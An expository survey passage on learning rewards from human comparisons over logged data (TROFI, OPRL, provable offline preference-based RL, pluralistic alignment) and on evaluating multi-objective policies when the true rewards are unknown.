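An objective like pain or comfort has no obvious formula, so the designer has to learn its reward from people's judgements. Sestini and colleagues developed TROFI to do this with logs of video-game play. It has four steps:

1. Someone ranks a sample of the logged runs from best to worst.
2. The algorithm repeatedly picks two ranked runs and cuts a short segment from each at random. A network that predicts a reward for each state trains to give the segment from the better run a higher total, using the Bradley–Terry loss.
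3. The network labels every step in the log with a reward.
4. An offline algorithm called TD3+BC trains a policy on the labelled log.

Step 2 saves the judge time, since one ranking produces many training pairs, but it mislabels some of them. A run that starts well but ends in a fall may rank below a mediocre one, and its good opening is then labeled worse than a segment from the mediocre run. The method relies on such errors averaging out.

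Like the method of Lin and colleagues, TD3+BC combines Q-learning with a penalty for differing from the logged actions. It also divides the estimated value of each action by the average size of these values, so multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't change the balance between value and penalty. With a reward vector, the relative scale of the components would still matter.

Sestini and colleagues tested TROFI on recordings of three simulated robots from D4RL. The table shows scores averaged over the robots, with 0 for a random policy and 100 for an expert. The "selective imitation" column shows DWBC, an imitation method that also received expert runs and uses them to decide which logged actions to copy.

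| Log | True reward | TROFI | Constant reward | Imitation | Selective imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 63.8 | 70.7 | 37.8 | 26.0 | 53.6 |
| Medium, replayed | 62.2 | 61.4 | 27.5 | 20.9 | 16.3 |
| Medium and expert | 99.2 | 101.1 | 40.2 | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| Expert | 105.6 | 105.9 | 40.0 | 90.9 | 102.2 |

TROFI almost matches the true reward on average. Sestini and colleagues tried ranking 100%, 50%, 10% and 5% of each log. When the same share is used for every log, TROFI averages between 80.0 and 82.3, depending on the share, against 82.7 for the true reward. Its average rises to 84.8 when the best share is picked for each log, but a designer who has only a log can't run the policies to find that share, so the same-share averages are the fairer comparison. They are still a good result, especially since 5% of the hopper log is only ten runs.

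A program, not a person, ranked the runs by their true returns. When Sestini and colleagues moved 20% of the runs to random places in the ranking, the score on one log fell only from 92.5 to 90.0, but a person's mistakes are unlikely to be random.

The cases where TROFI did better may help explain why Pb-MORL appeared to outperform training on the specified rewards. On the medium log for HalfCheetah, TD3+BC's value estimates had a correlation of 0.14 with the discounted rewards when it trained on the true reward, and 0.56 when it trained on TROFI's learned reward. When Sestini and colleagues rescaled the true reward to look more like the learned one, performance improved. This supports the view that a learned reward can lead to better performance because it is easier to optimise, even if it contains no extra information about the task.

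### Choosing questions from the log

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) describes OPRL, a method that chooses which recorded segments to compare. OPRL trains several reward networks from different starting points. If a share $p$ of the networks predicts that the first segment of a pair is better, their disagreement is $p(1-p)$, which is 0 when they all agree and highest at an even split. OPRL collects a preference for the pair with the highest disagreement, retrains the networks, and repeats. It then labels the log with predicted rewards and trains a policy with an existing offline algorithm.

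Before testing this, they checked whether standard D4RL logs need a correct reward by replacing every reward with zero or with the log's average. By their criterion, this made a substantial difference on only five of 17 tasks. On the expert log for HalfCheetah, the average reward led to a score of 511, compared with 468 for the true reward. The algorithm they used becomes plain imitation when all rewards are zero, which is enough if the log contains only good behaviour. These results are a reason for caution about all such benchmarks, but they don't undermine TROFI's results, because a constant reward cut performance by more than half in its tests, which used a different algorithm.

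On two maze tasks where the reward mattered, OPRL closed 94% and 86% of the gap between a random policy's performance and the performance reached with the true reward. With randomly chosen questions, the figures were 78% and 72%. Random questions did better on a traffic task, and each result averages only three runs, so the advantage of OPRL's question selection over random choice is likely but not certain.

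OPRL also learned behaviours that the log doesn't show as a whole. One log contained only trips between random points in an open maze. From comparisons of short segments, OPRL learned to circle the maze anticlockwise without stopping, although no recorded trip went all the way round. From 1,000 random runs of a cart with a pole attached, it learned three behaviours, each from a separate set of answers to such comparisons. One policy kept the pole balanced for an average of 111 of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the log. The other two swung the pole clockwise and anticlockwise.

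Six people also tried the method. Each answered 100 randomly chosen questions, and the resulting policies for reaching a goal in a maze scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 with the true reward. Pooling everyone's answers gave better results than using most individuals' answers, as expected when all participants teach the same goal. This wouldn't carry over to a dispatcher and a passenger who want different things.

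TROFI and OPRL each learn a single reward. The cart experiment comes close to multi-objective learning because three rewards came from one log, but Shin and colleagues trained a separate policy on each reward and didn't look for trade-offs between the rewards.

### Why the log needs coverage twice

A log that records rewards only has to contain the states the desired policy would visit and the actions it would take. When the rewards are inferred from comparisons instead, the compared pairs must also show how good that policy is on each objective.

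The running robot illustrates the difference. Policies A and B have true returns of (10, 2) and (7, 7) on speed and energy saving. Suppose the log contains plenty of runs from both, and from a weaker version of B that returns (5, 5), but the judge has only compared B with its weaker version, saying which run was faster. The learner models this judgement as $a$ times speed plus $b$ times energy saving. B scores 2 higher than its weaker version on both objectives, so the learned difference is $2a + 2b$, which equals the correct value of 2 whenever $a + b = 1$. If the learner learns $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, policy A has a learned speed of 10. If it learns $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, A has a learned speed of 2 and looks like the slowest of the three.

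The judge's answers don't separate speed from energy saving, even though the log covers A well and the question was about speed alone. More answers about the same two policies can't separate them. Comparing A with B would, because A and B differ by 3 on speed and by −5 on energy saving. That comparison gives $3a - 5b = 3$, which together with $a + b = 1$ has only one solution, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$.

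Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this double requirement into a guarantee for a single reward. Their algorithm finds the reward function that best fits the comparisons and keeps it, along with every other reward function that fits them nearly as well. It does the same for models of how the environment behaves. It then chooses the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a reference policy across all these candidates. It needs the reference policy because comparisons reveal only differences between returns.

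In the robot example, suppose B is the reference policy and the candidates for the speed component are $a = 1$ and $b = 1$. A's advantage over B is 3 under one candidate and −5 under the other, so the algorithm keeps B. A user who wants speed misses out on A, the faster policy, but avoids the risk that A was much slower.

For any target policy $\pi^*$, the chosen policy $\hat{\pi}$ satisfies, with high probability,

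$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\leq\; C_r\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,L_r}{N}} \;+\; H\,r_{\max}\,C_P\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,L_P}{N}} .$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $H$ the number of steps in an episode, $r_{\max}$ the highest possible total reward and $c$ a constant. $L_r$ and $L_P$ grow with the variety of reward functions and environment models, respectively, that the learner considers. The guarantee assumes that these include the true reward function and the true environment model.

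The first term is the loss from not knowing the reward. Its coverage number $C_r$ compares how wrong a candidate reward can be about the target's advantage over the reference with how wrong it is on the compared pairs. In the robot example, the wrong candidate makes no error on the compared pairs but a large one on A, so $C_r$ is infinite. The second term is the loss from not knowing the environment. Its coverage number $C_P$ is finite if the log contains the target's states and actions. The two terms are added, so good coverage of one kind can't make up for poor coverage of the other.

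When one run is clearly better, the judge almost always picks it, so the answers give little information about how much better it is. The factor $\kappa$ reflects this. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\kappa$ is about 5 if total rewards differ by at most 1, and about 150 if they can differ by 5. Achieving the same bound on the first term takes almost 900 times as many comparisons when $\kappa$ is 150 as when it is 5.

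Comparisons of whole runs also require stricter coverage than recorded rewards do. For example, an agent might choose action X or Y at each of two steps, with only the runs XY and YX in the log. Both actions appear at both steps, so a learner with recorded rewards could see which action is better at each step and combine the best ones. With only comparisons, the two runs would tie whether X is better by 1 at both steps or Y is, so the learner can't tell whether XX or YY is the best policy.

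Zhan and colleagues prove that on some tasks, no algorithm can get close to the best policy from comparisons of whole runs, however many comparisons it has, even if the log contains every step of that policy reasonably often. The log may need to contain whole runs like those of the best policy, which is a much stronger requirement. If the recorded policy chooses the best policy's action half the time at each of ten steps, it completes the best policy's whole run only once in 1,024 attempts on average.

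The robot that learned to circle the maze is consistent with this worst case, because short segments reveal more about single steps than whole runs do, and a network that predicts similar rewards for similar states can be wrong in fewer ways than the worst case allows. But the guarantee doesn't cover TROFI or OPRL, because both train on a fitted reward function instead of optimizing for the least favourable one. TD3+BC penalizes actions that differ from those in the log, which helps keep TROFI's policy away from unfamiliar actions, but the policy can still favour logged actions whose fitted rewards are wrong.

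The two kinds of coverage often depend on different data. *TROFI* uses a ranked sample and a larger unranked log, and *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly uses a few labelled pairs and a set of unlabelled runs. Adding unlabelled runs can improve knowledge of the environment, but improving the reward requires more informative comparisons.

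### From one reward to several

Drago and colleagues come closest to learning a reward vector from a fixed dataset. They use recorded comparisons to fit a model that allows "incomparable" as an answer, and leave policy training to standard multi-objective methods. Their error bound has one part that shrinks during fitting and another that may not. The work is theoretical and provides no evidence about how good the resulting policies would be on a real log.

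In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) learn a separate reward for each of several parties from recorded comparisons. They mainly study single decisions, such as a language model's answer to a prompt, and also cover sequences of decisions. They assume that every party's reward is a mixture of a few shared components. With ten parties and 100 features, separate rewards would need 1,000 numbers. With two shared components, 200 numbers describe the components and 20 more describe the parties' mixtures. Because the components are shared, each party's comparisons help estimate the other parties' rewards.

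The guarantee is similar in form to that of Zhan and colleagues. The algorithm builds a range of plausible rewards for each party and chooses the policy with the highest welfare under pessimistic assumptions. The bound on lost welfare depends on the number of parties, the structure they share, and how well the comparisons cover the relevant choices. Welfare can be the sum of the parties' returns, their product, or the return of the worst-off party. This choice affects the result in the paper's example, where one party values three options at 1, 0.5 and 0 and the other values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. The product and the worst-off rule both select the middle option, but all three options tie under the sum.

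Zhong and colleagues assume that the log records who gave each answer and that nobody answers strategically. The method produces one collective policy, so users can't choose another trade-off afterwards. The shared components also don't amount to named objectives such as speed and safety, because any two independent mixtures of them would explain the parties' rewards equally well.

None of these methods learns a reward for each objective from a log and then trains policies for a range of trade-offs on the same log. A designer could build such a system from existing parts, for example by learning two rewards from a log with OPRL's method, labelling the log with them, and then training PEDA on it. She would have to check the scale of the rewards, any leaks between them, and both kinds of coverage for every policy she wants to offer.

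### Writing, comparing or imitating

When the log contains the outcome, calculating the reward afterwards is usually the best choice. It takes little effort, it labels every step, and other people can inspect and dispute the formula. In intensive care, this works for survival and length of stay, provided that clinicians decide the follow-up period and how to count early deaths before anyone trains a policy.

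Comparisons are worth the effort when no formula for the reward exists. A nurse could compare two patients' records and say which course of treatment was harder to bear. She should see the treatments and symptoms but not whether the patients survived, because knowing that would probably influence her answer. The pairs should include cases where the harder course led to an earlier discharge, so that the learned reward doesn't confuse how hard a treatment was to bear with how long the patient stayed in hospital. Each comparison would take her much longer than comparing two short robot clips.

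*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes methods that skip the reward and train a policy directly on comparisons of logged segments. Skipping the reward removes a source of error, but it leaves the designer without a reward to re-weight when a user's priorities change. Sestini and colleagues prefer to keep a reward model for a similar reason: games change daily during production, and developers can use the same model to retrain and evaluate new agents.

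Imitation needs the fewest assumptions when the log is good. On a set of robot-hand tasks, it averaged 59 points, while TD3+BC averaged 10 with the true reward and 11 with TROFI's reward. But on logs of mixed quality, imitation copies the bad behaviour along with the good. Imitating only selected behaviour helped in some cases, but it scored 55 on the logs that mix medium and expert runs, while TROFI scored 101.

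Choosing which cases to imitate is riskier in a hospital. A researcher who copies only the treatments of patients who survived will mostly copy what clinicians do for people who were less ill. The policy may then recommend mild treatment for patients who need more. She should instead have clinicians select well-treated cases, including some where the patient died, and compare patients who were equally ill on arrival. Even then, training on one group of cases selected for survival and another selected for short stays gives her two policies. She gets a compromise between them only if some clinicians already practised it.

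## Judging the policies when the true rewards are unknown

The hospital estimates could draw on recorded deaths and discharge dates. A designer who learns a reward for comfort or wear from people's answers has no such record to score her policies against. She can't score them with the learned reward, because any policy that exploits its errors would score well. Researchers therefore test their methods on tasks with known rewards, which they hide from the learner.

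### Scripted teachers and oracle runs as evidence

Mu et al. and Adikari et al. use scripted teachers that compute their answers from the specified rewards, which the learner never sees. After training, both groups score the policies on those same rewards and compare the scores with those of an oracle run.

This design tests whether a method can recover a known answer. If the policies come close to the oracle run, the comparisons contained enough information and the learner used it. Researchers can also repeat the experiment with fewer questions or more wrong answers, which would be slow and expensive with people.

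Scoring policies with a scripted teacher's reward can't test how a method performs when nobody knows the true reward. Suppose one battery controller learns about wear from a scripted teacher that only counts discharges, and another learns from a battery engineer. The first delivers 50 kWh in a single step, and the second spreads the same energy over ten. The standard evaluation also counts discharges, so it would give the first controller the better score, even though that controller is harder on the battery.

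Scripted teachers are also more consistent than people. Mu and colleagues justify their method partly by noting that annotators contradict each other, for instance over aggressive and cautious driving. But their experiments involved no people, and they acknowledge that real answers may not be consistent and transitive, as they assume. People also depart from a specified reward in systematic ways, which randomly flipping a scripted teacher's answers doesn't imitate. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments on a single-objective task, with each segment's true return displayed above it. A scripted teacher would always choose the segment with the higher return, but in some kinds of comparison most of the volunteers still preferred the other one, because behaviour that scores well can look clumsy or indirect.

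The way researchers record returns can also make a method look better than it is. After every three episodes, Adikari and colleagues record the highest return among the last nine, separately for each teacher. They use this rule for every method, but it favours policies whose returns vary more. If returns are normally distributed, the highest of nine is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. A policy that averages 100 with a standard deviation of 5 would then score about 107, and one that averages 95 with a standard deviation of 20 would score about 125.

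### How accurate LEMUR's rewards were

Adikari and colleagues point out that a good return doesn't prove that a reward network has recovered a teacher's utility, because the learned reward may only correlate with that utility in the states the policy visits, so they also scored the rewards themselves. The last column of the table converts LEMUR's Trajectory Alignment Coefficient into the share of pairs of runs ranked in the right order, assuming no ties.

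| Task | Rank correlation over steps | Coefficient over whole runs | Pairs of runs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MO-Hopper | 0.945 | 0.856 | 93% |
| MO-Cheetah | 0.710 | 0.898 | 95% |
| MO-MetaWorld | 0.520 | 0.347 | 67% |
| MO-LunarLander | not reported | not reported | not reported |

On MO-MetaWorld, the learned rewards put a third of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with half for random guessing. The appendix has tables for the first three tasks but not for MO-LunarLander. That omission matters because MO-LunarLander has four reward components, the most of any task in the study, and each teacher gives two of them a weight of only 0.05. Those components should be the hardest to learn from a teacher's answers.

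The scores for whole runs are coarse because they come from a population of only six policies, which gives 15 pairs per teacher if each policy contributes one run. With two teachers, a single pair in the wrong order lowers the average from 1 to 0.933, which is what the fairness baseline FPbRL scored on MO-Hopper. LEMUR's 0.856 corresponds to about two wrong pairs out of 30, so FPbRL's surprising lead on this measure may amount to one pair.

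### Trials with people

Adikari and colleagues also tried LEMUR on MO-Cheetah with two of the authors as human teachers. One had written instructions to prefer fast running, and the other to prefer calm, low-effort movement. Each judged 200 pairs of video clips in eight sessions of 25, which took less than 30 minutes in total, or under nine seconds per pair on average. They could also call two clips equal or skip a pair they found incomparable. After each session, the agent trained for another 60,000 steps.

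The researchers judged the policies by looking at the gaits. An agent trained only on the first teacher's answers took long, bounding strides, and one trained only on the second's moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. They describe a LEMUR policy trained on both sets of answers as a balance between the two. The trial is good evidence that a few hundred quick human answers can produce visibly different gaits. The researchers don't report a measure of how well the compromise suited either teacher, although the simulator computes speed and effort at every step. Adikari and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and recommend a larger study with independent participants.

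Torne and colleagues have stronger evidence because they counted how often real robots completed their tasks, a measure that didn't depend on any learned reward. But according to the paper, three of its authors did work that included collecting the preferences, so the judges may not have been independent.

Other recent studies recruited participants but tested something else:

- In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), participants looked at pictures of indoor scenes and said how fast a robot should move, how direct its route should be and how much distance it should keep. Language models turned these wishes into rules and weight vectors, which the participants rated positively. The robot didn't act on the weights during the study, so the participants rated a description of their wishes and never saw the resulting behaviour.
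- In *CRED* (2026), participants compared pairs of robot trajectories, with six questions per task. The researchers scored the learned rewards by their correlation with ground-truth rewards. This makes sense only if the participants adopted the priorities that those rewards describe.
- For *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), 21 paid online workers chose AI-generated magazine covers, balancing realism against vivid colour. They were independent judges with two real objectives, but the researchers set the editorial goal, and the task involved no reinforcement learning.

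In none of these studies did independent people compare the final policies of an agent trained on a learned reward vector.

### Why hypervolume can't compare learned reward vectors

Hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of policies dominates, can be misleading when it is computed from learned rewards instead of the true ones. The three policies for the running robot illustrate this. Their true returns on speed and energy saving are (10, 2) for A, (7, 7) for B and (2, 10) for C.

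Suppose one team learns the correct rewards and finds all three policies. These policies have a hypervolume of 61, measured from the reference point (0, 0). A second team learns an energy component that is three times too large, and misses B as a result. Its two policies have learned returns of (10, 6) and (2, 30), so it reports a higher hypervolume than the first team, 108, even though its policies would score only 36 on the true rewards.

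Agreeing on a scale doesn't solve the problem. Suppose both teams have the right scale, but one finds only B and the other finds A and C. Their hypervolumes are 49 and 36, so B looks better. If both reward components are too high by 0.2 at each of 50 steps, every return rises by 10. The hypervolumes become 289 and 336, and the order reverses. Moving the reference point to (−10, −10) has the same effect. Comparisons of equally long segments can't determine such a constant, so the ranking may depend on whichever constant training happens to produce.

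Adikari and colleagues warn that, for these reasons, hypervolumes aren't comparable between environments. The same warning applies to hypervolumes computed with two different learned reward vectors for the same environment. Hypervolume can still compare two training algorithms that use the same fixed learned reward vector and reference point, but an algorithm can then also score higher by being better at exploiting the vector's errors.

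### Held-out comparisons

A designer with a real task needs ways to check policies without knowing the true rewards. Suppose a taxi company has six driving policies that trade off speed against comfort, and it learned the comfort reward from passengers' comparisons.

The company can keep some of those comparisons out of training and count how many the reward network predicts correctly. Collecting 200 extra answers takes about 33 minutes at ten seconds each. If the network gets 80% of them right, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. All answers about the same pair of trips have to go into either the training set or the test set, so that the network isn't tested on pairs it saw in training. Holding back all the answers of a few passengers also tests whether the network can predict the answers of people it hasn't learned from.

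The company should ask some questions twice to estimate the highest possible score. If passengers give the same answer 82% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and equally likely on every question, they make a mistake on 10% of questions ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$). Even a perfect reward network would then predict only 90% of their answers.

This check detects a network that has memorised its training answers or learned little from them. It misses faults that don't affect the answers, such as a wrong constant, and errors on behaviour that the test pairs don't include. The answers also become outdated as the policies improve. When Torne and colleagues trained a robot to fold shorts over several rounds, annotators first judged whether each fold happened at all, and later looked at wrinkles and alignment. A network could predict all the early answers and still be useless for choosing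 between two competent policies. Torne and colleagues also used held-out accuracy to decide which version of their reward network to keep. A designer who does the same needs a second held-out set for the final check, because accuracy on the first will slightly overstate how good the chosen version is.

### Measurements and changes of weight

Two further checks need no judges. One compares each learned objective with instrument readings. A clock measures speed directly, and an accelerometer measures hard braking, which is one part of comfort. Twenty ten-minute trips with each of the six policies take 20 hours of driving, or much less in a simulator. If one policy scores higher than another on learned comfort but brakes hard twice as often, the company should distrust the comfort reward. The check can't detect faults in the parts of comfort that no instrument records, such as whether passengers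 feel safe. It also becomes less useful if the company keeps adjusting the reward until the braking figures look right, because braking is then another proxy that the policies are selected on.

The other check is to change a weight and see whether behaviour changes as expected. With weighted sums, theory makes a definite prediction. Suppose the company trains one policy with a comfort weight of 0.2 and another with 0.8, and each is the best policy for its weights. Let $c$ and $s$ be the changes in the learned comfort and speed returns from the first policy to the second. Then

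$$0.8\,c + 0.2\,s \geq 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2\,c + 0.8\,s \leq 0 .$$

If comfort fell by 1, speed would have to rise by at least 4 to meet the first condition and by at most 0.25 to meet the second. No change in speed can do both, so the learned comfort return can't fall when its weight goes up. With more than two objectives, the same holds if the other weights stay in the same proportions to each other.

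This check helps locate a fault. If learned comfort falls as its weight rises, policy training has failed, because at least one policy isn't the best for its weights. If learned comfort rises but passengers get a rougher ride, the learned reward is wrong. Five weight settings with 20 simulated trips each are usually enough to reveal a large fault of either kind. The check can't show whether a weight of 0.5 gives the balance a user expects. A lack of change also isn't always a fault. On the original treasure map, for example, the same route is best for the submarine at every treasure weight above 0.128.

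Torne and colleagues ran a similar test but changed the requested scores instead of the weights. In a simulated task, their robot had to place a nut on one of two pegs. The demonstrations included fast and slow runs for the left peg but only slow ones for the right. The trained policy could place the nut on either peg on request, and it was faster on the right peg than any of the demonstrations for that peg. This is convincing evidence that the policy had learned speed and position separately, because copying whole demonstrations couldn't have produced a fast run on the right peg.

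### Comparing the final policies

The most direct evidence comes from people who compare the finished policies without knowing which is which. These judges should not be the people who trained the reward, and they should see complete trips from the same starting conditions, in random order. The comparison doesn't use the learned reward, so a policy can't win by exploiting errors in it.

The number of comparisons depends on how small a difference the company wants to detect. Suppose judges prefer the new policy in 60% of comparisons, and the company wants to distinguish this from 50%, which would mean no overall preference. If the true rate is 50%, the observed rate over $n$ comparisons has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. To limit false alarms to 5%, the company accepts a difference only if the observed rate is at least 1.96 standard errors away from 50%. To have an 80% chance of passing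 that threshold when the true rate is 60%, the threshold must lie 0.84 standard errors below 60%, where the standard error is now $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}/\sqrt{n} = 0.49/\sqrt{n}$. This gives

$$0.6 - \frac{0.84 \times 0.49}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.5 + \frac{1.96 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{n}},$$

so $\sqrt{n} \approx 13.9$ and $n \approx 194$.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
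| 55% | 783 | 2.2 hours |
| 60% | 194 | 32 minutes |
| 70% | 47 | 8 minutes |

An outsider could therefore have compared two of LEMUR's policies in about the time one of its human teachers spent on training. Comfort takes longer to judge because people can't feel a car brake by watching a video. If each comparison takes two ten-minute rides, 194 comparisons take about 65 hours.

The calculation assumes that all answers are independent. If each judge gives 20 answers, and answers from the same judge have a correlation of 0.1, the company needs $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$ times as many answers, or about 563. Asking many people a few questions each is therefore better. Testing all 15 pairs of the six policies would take 15 times as many comparisons and make false alarms likely, so the company should first use the cheaper checks to rule out some policies.

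Judges should be able to say they can't choose. Drago and colleagues cite an argument by the economist Robert Aumann that forcing a decision on someone who can't make one violates her rationality. They also distinguish two reasons why a person might be undecided. One is that the question is unclear or the information incomplete, and the other is that the person sees a real conflict between the objectives. The company can ask a follow-up question to find out which reason applies. If a quarter of the answers are undecided, it needs about 259 comparisons to get 194 clear ones, and it should report the undecided share alongside the win rate.

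A win rate doesn't measure how much better a policy is. A policy that is slightly smoother on 60% of trips and much rougher on the rest still wins 60% of the comparisons. Rare events are also easy to miss. If a policy causes a crash on one trip in 1,000, the chance of seeing a crash in 194 trips is only 18%. Safety therefore needs separate tests with far more trips, mostly in simulation.

### Letting the people affected choose

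The win rate for a pair of policies isn't enough to choose between them, because the dispatcher and the passengers may want different things. The company can let them try a few policies and say which they would accept. This can reveal a missing objective. If passengers reject all six policies because the cars stop too far from the kerb, no choice of weights will help, and the company has to add an objective and train again.

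Adikari and colleagues score a set of policies as though every teacher could find the one that suits her best. Real users have to find it by trial. Suppose one policy is worth 10 to a passenger on average and another 9, but the value of individual trips varies with a standard deviation of 2. She would prefer the worse policy 36% of the time after one ride with each, and 14% of the time after nine rides with each. Trying three policies for nine ten-minute rides each would take her four and a half hours, so the company can't offer many options.

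Her choice also reflects only what she notices, and she won't notice the wear on the brakes. The cars affect pedestrians and cyclists too, even if they never ride in one, so the company has to invite them separately. If the groups choose different policies, the company has to decide openly whose choice counts or run more than one policy.
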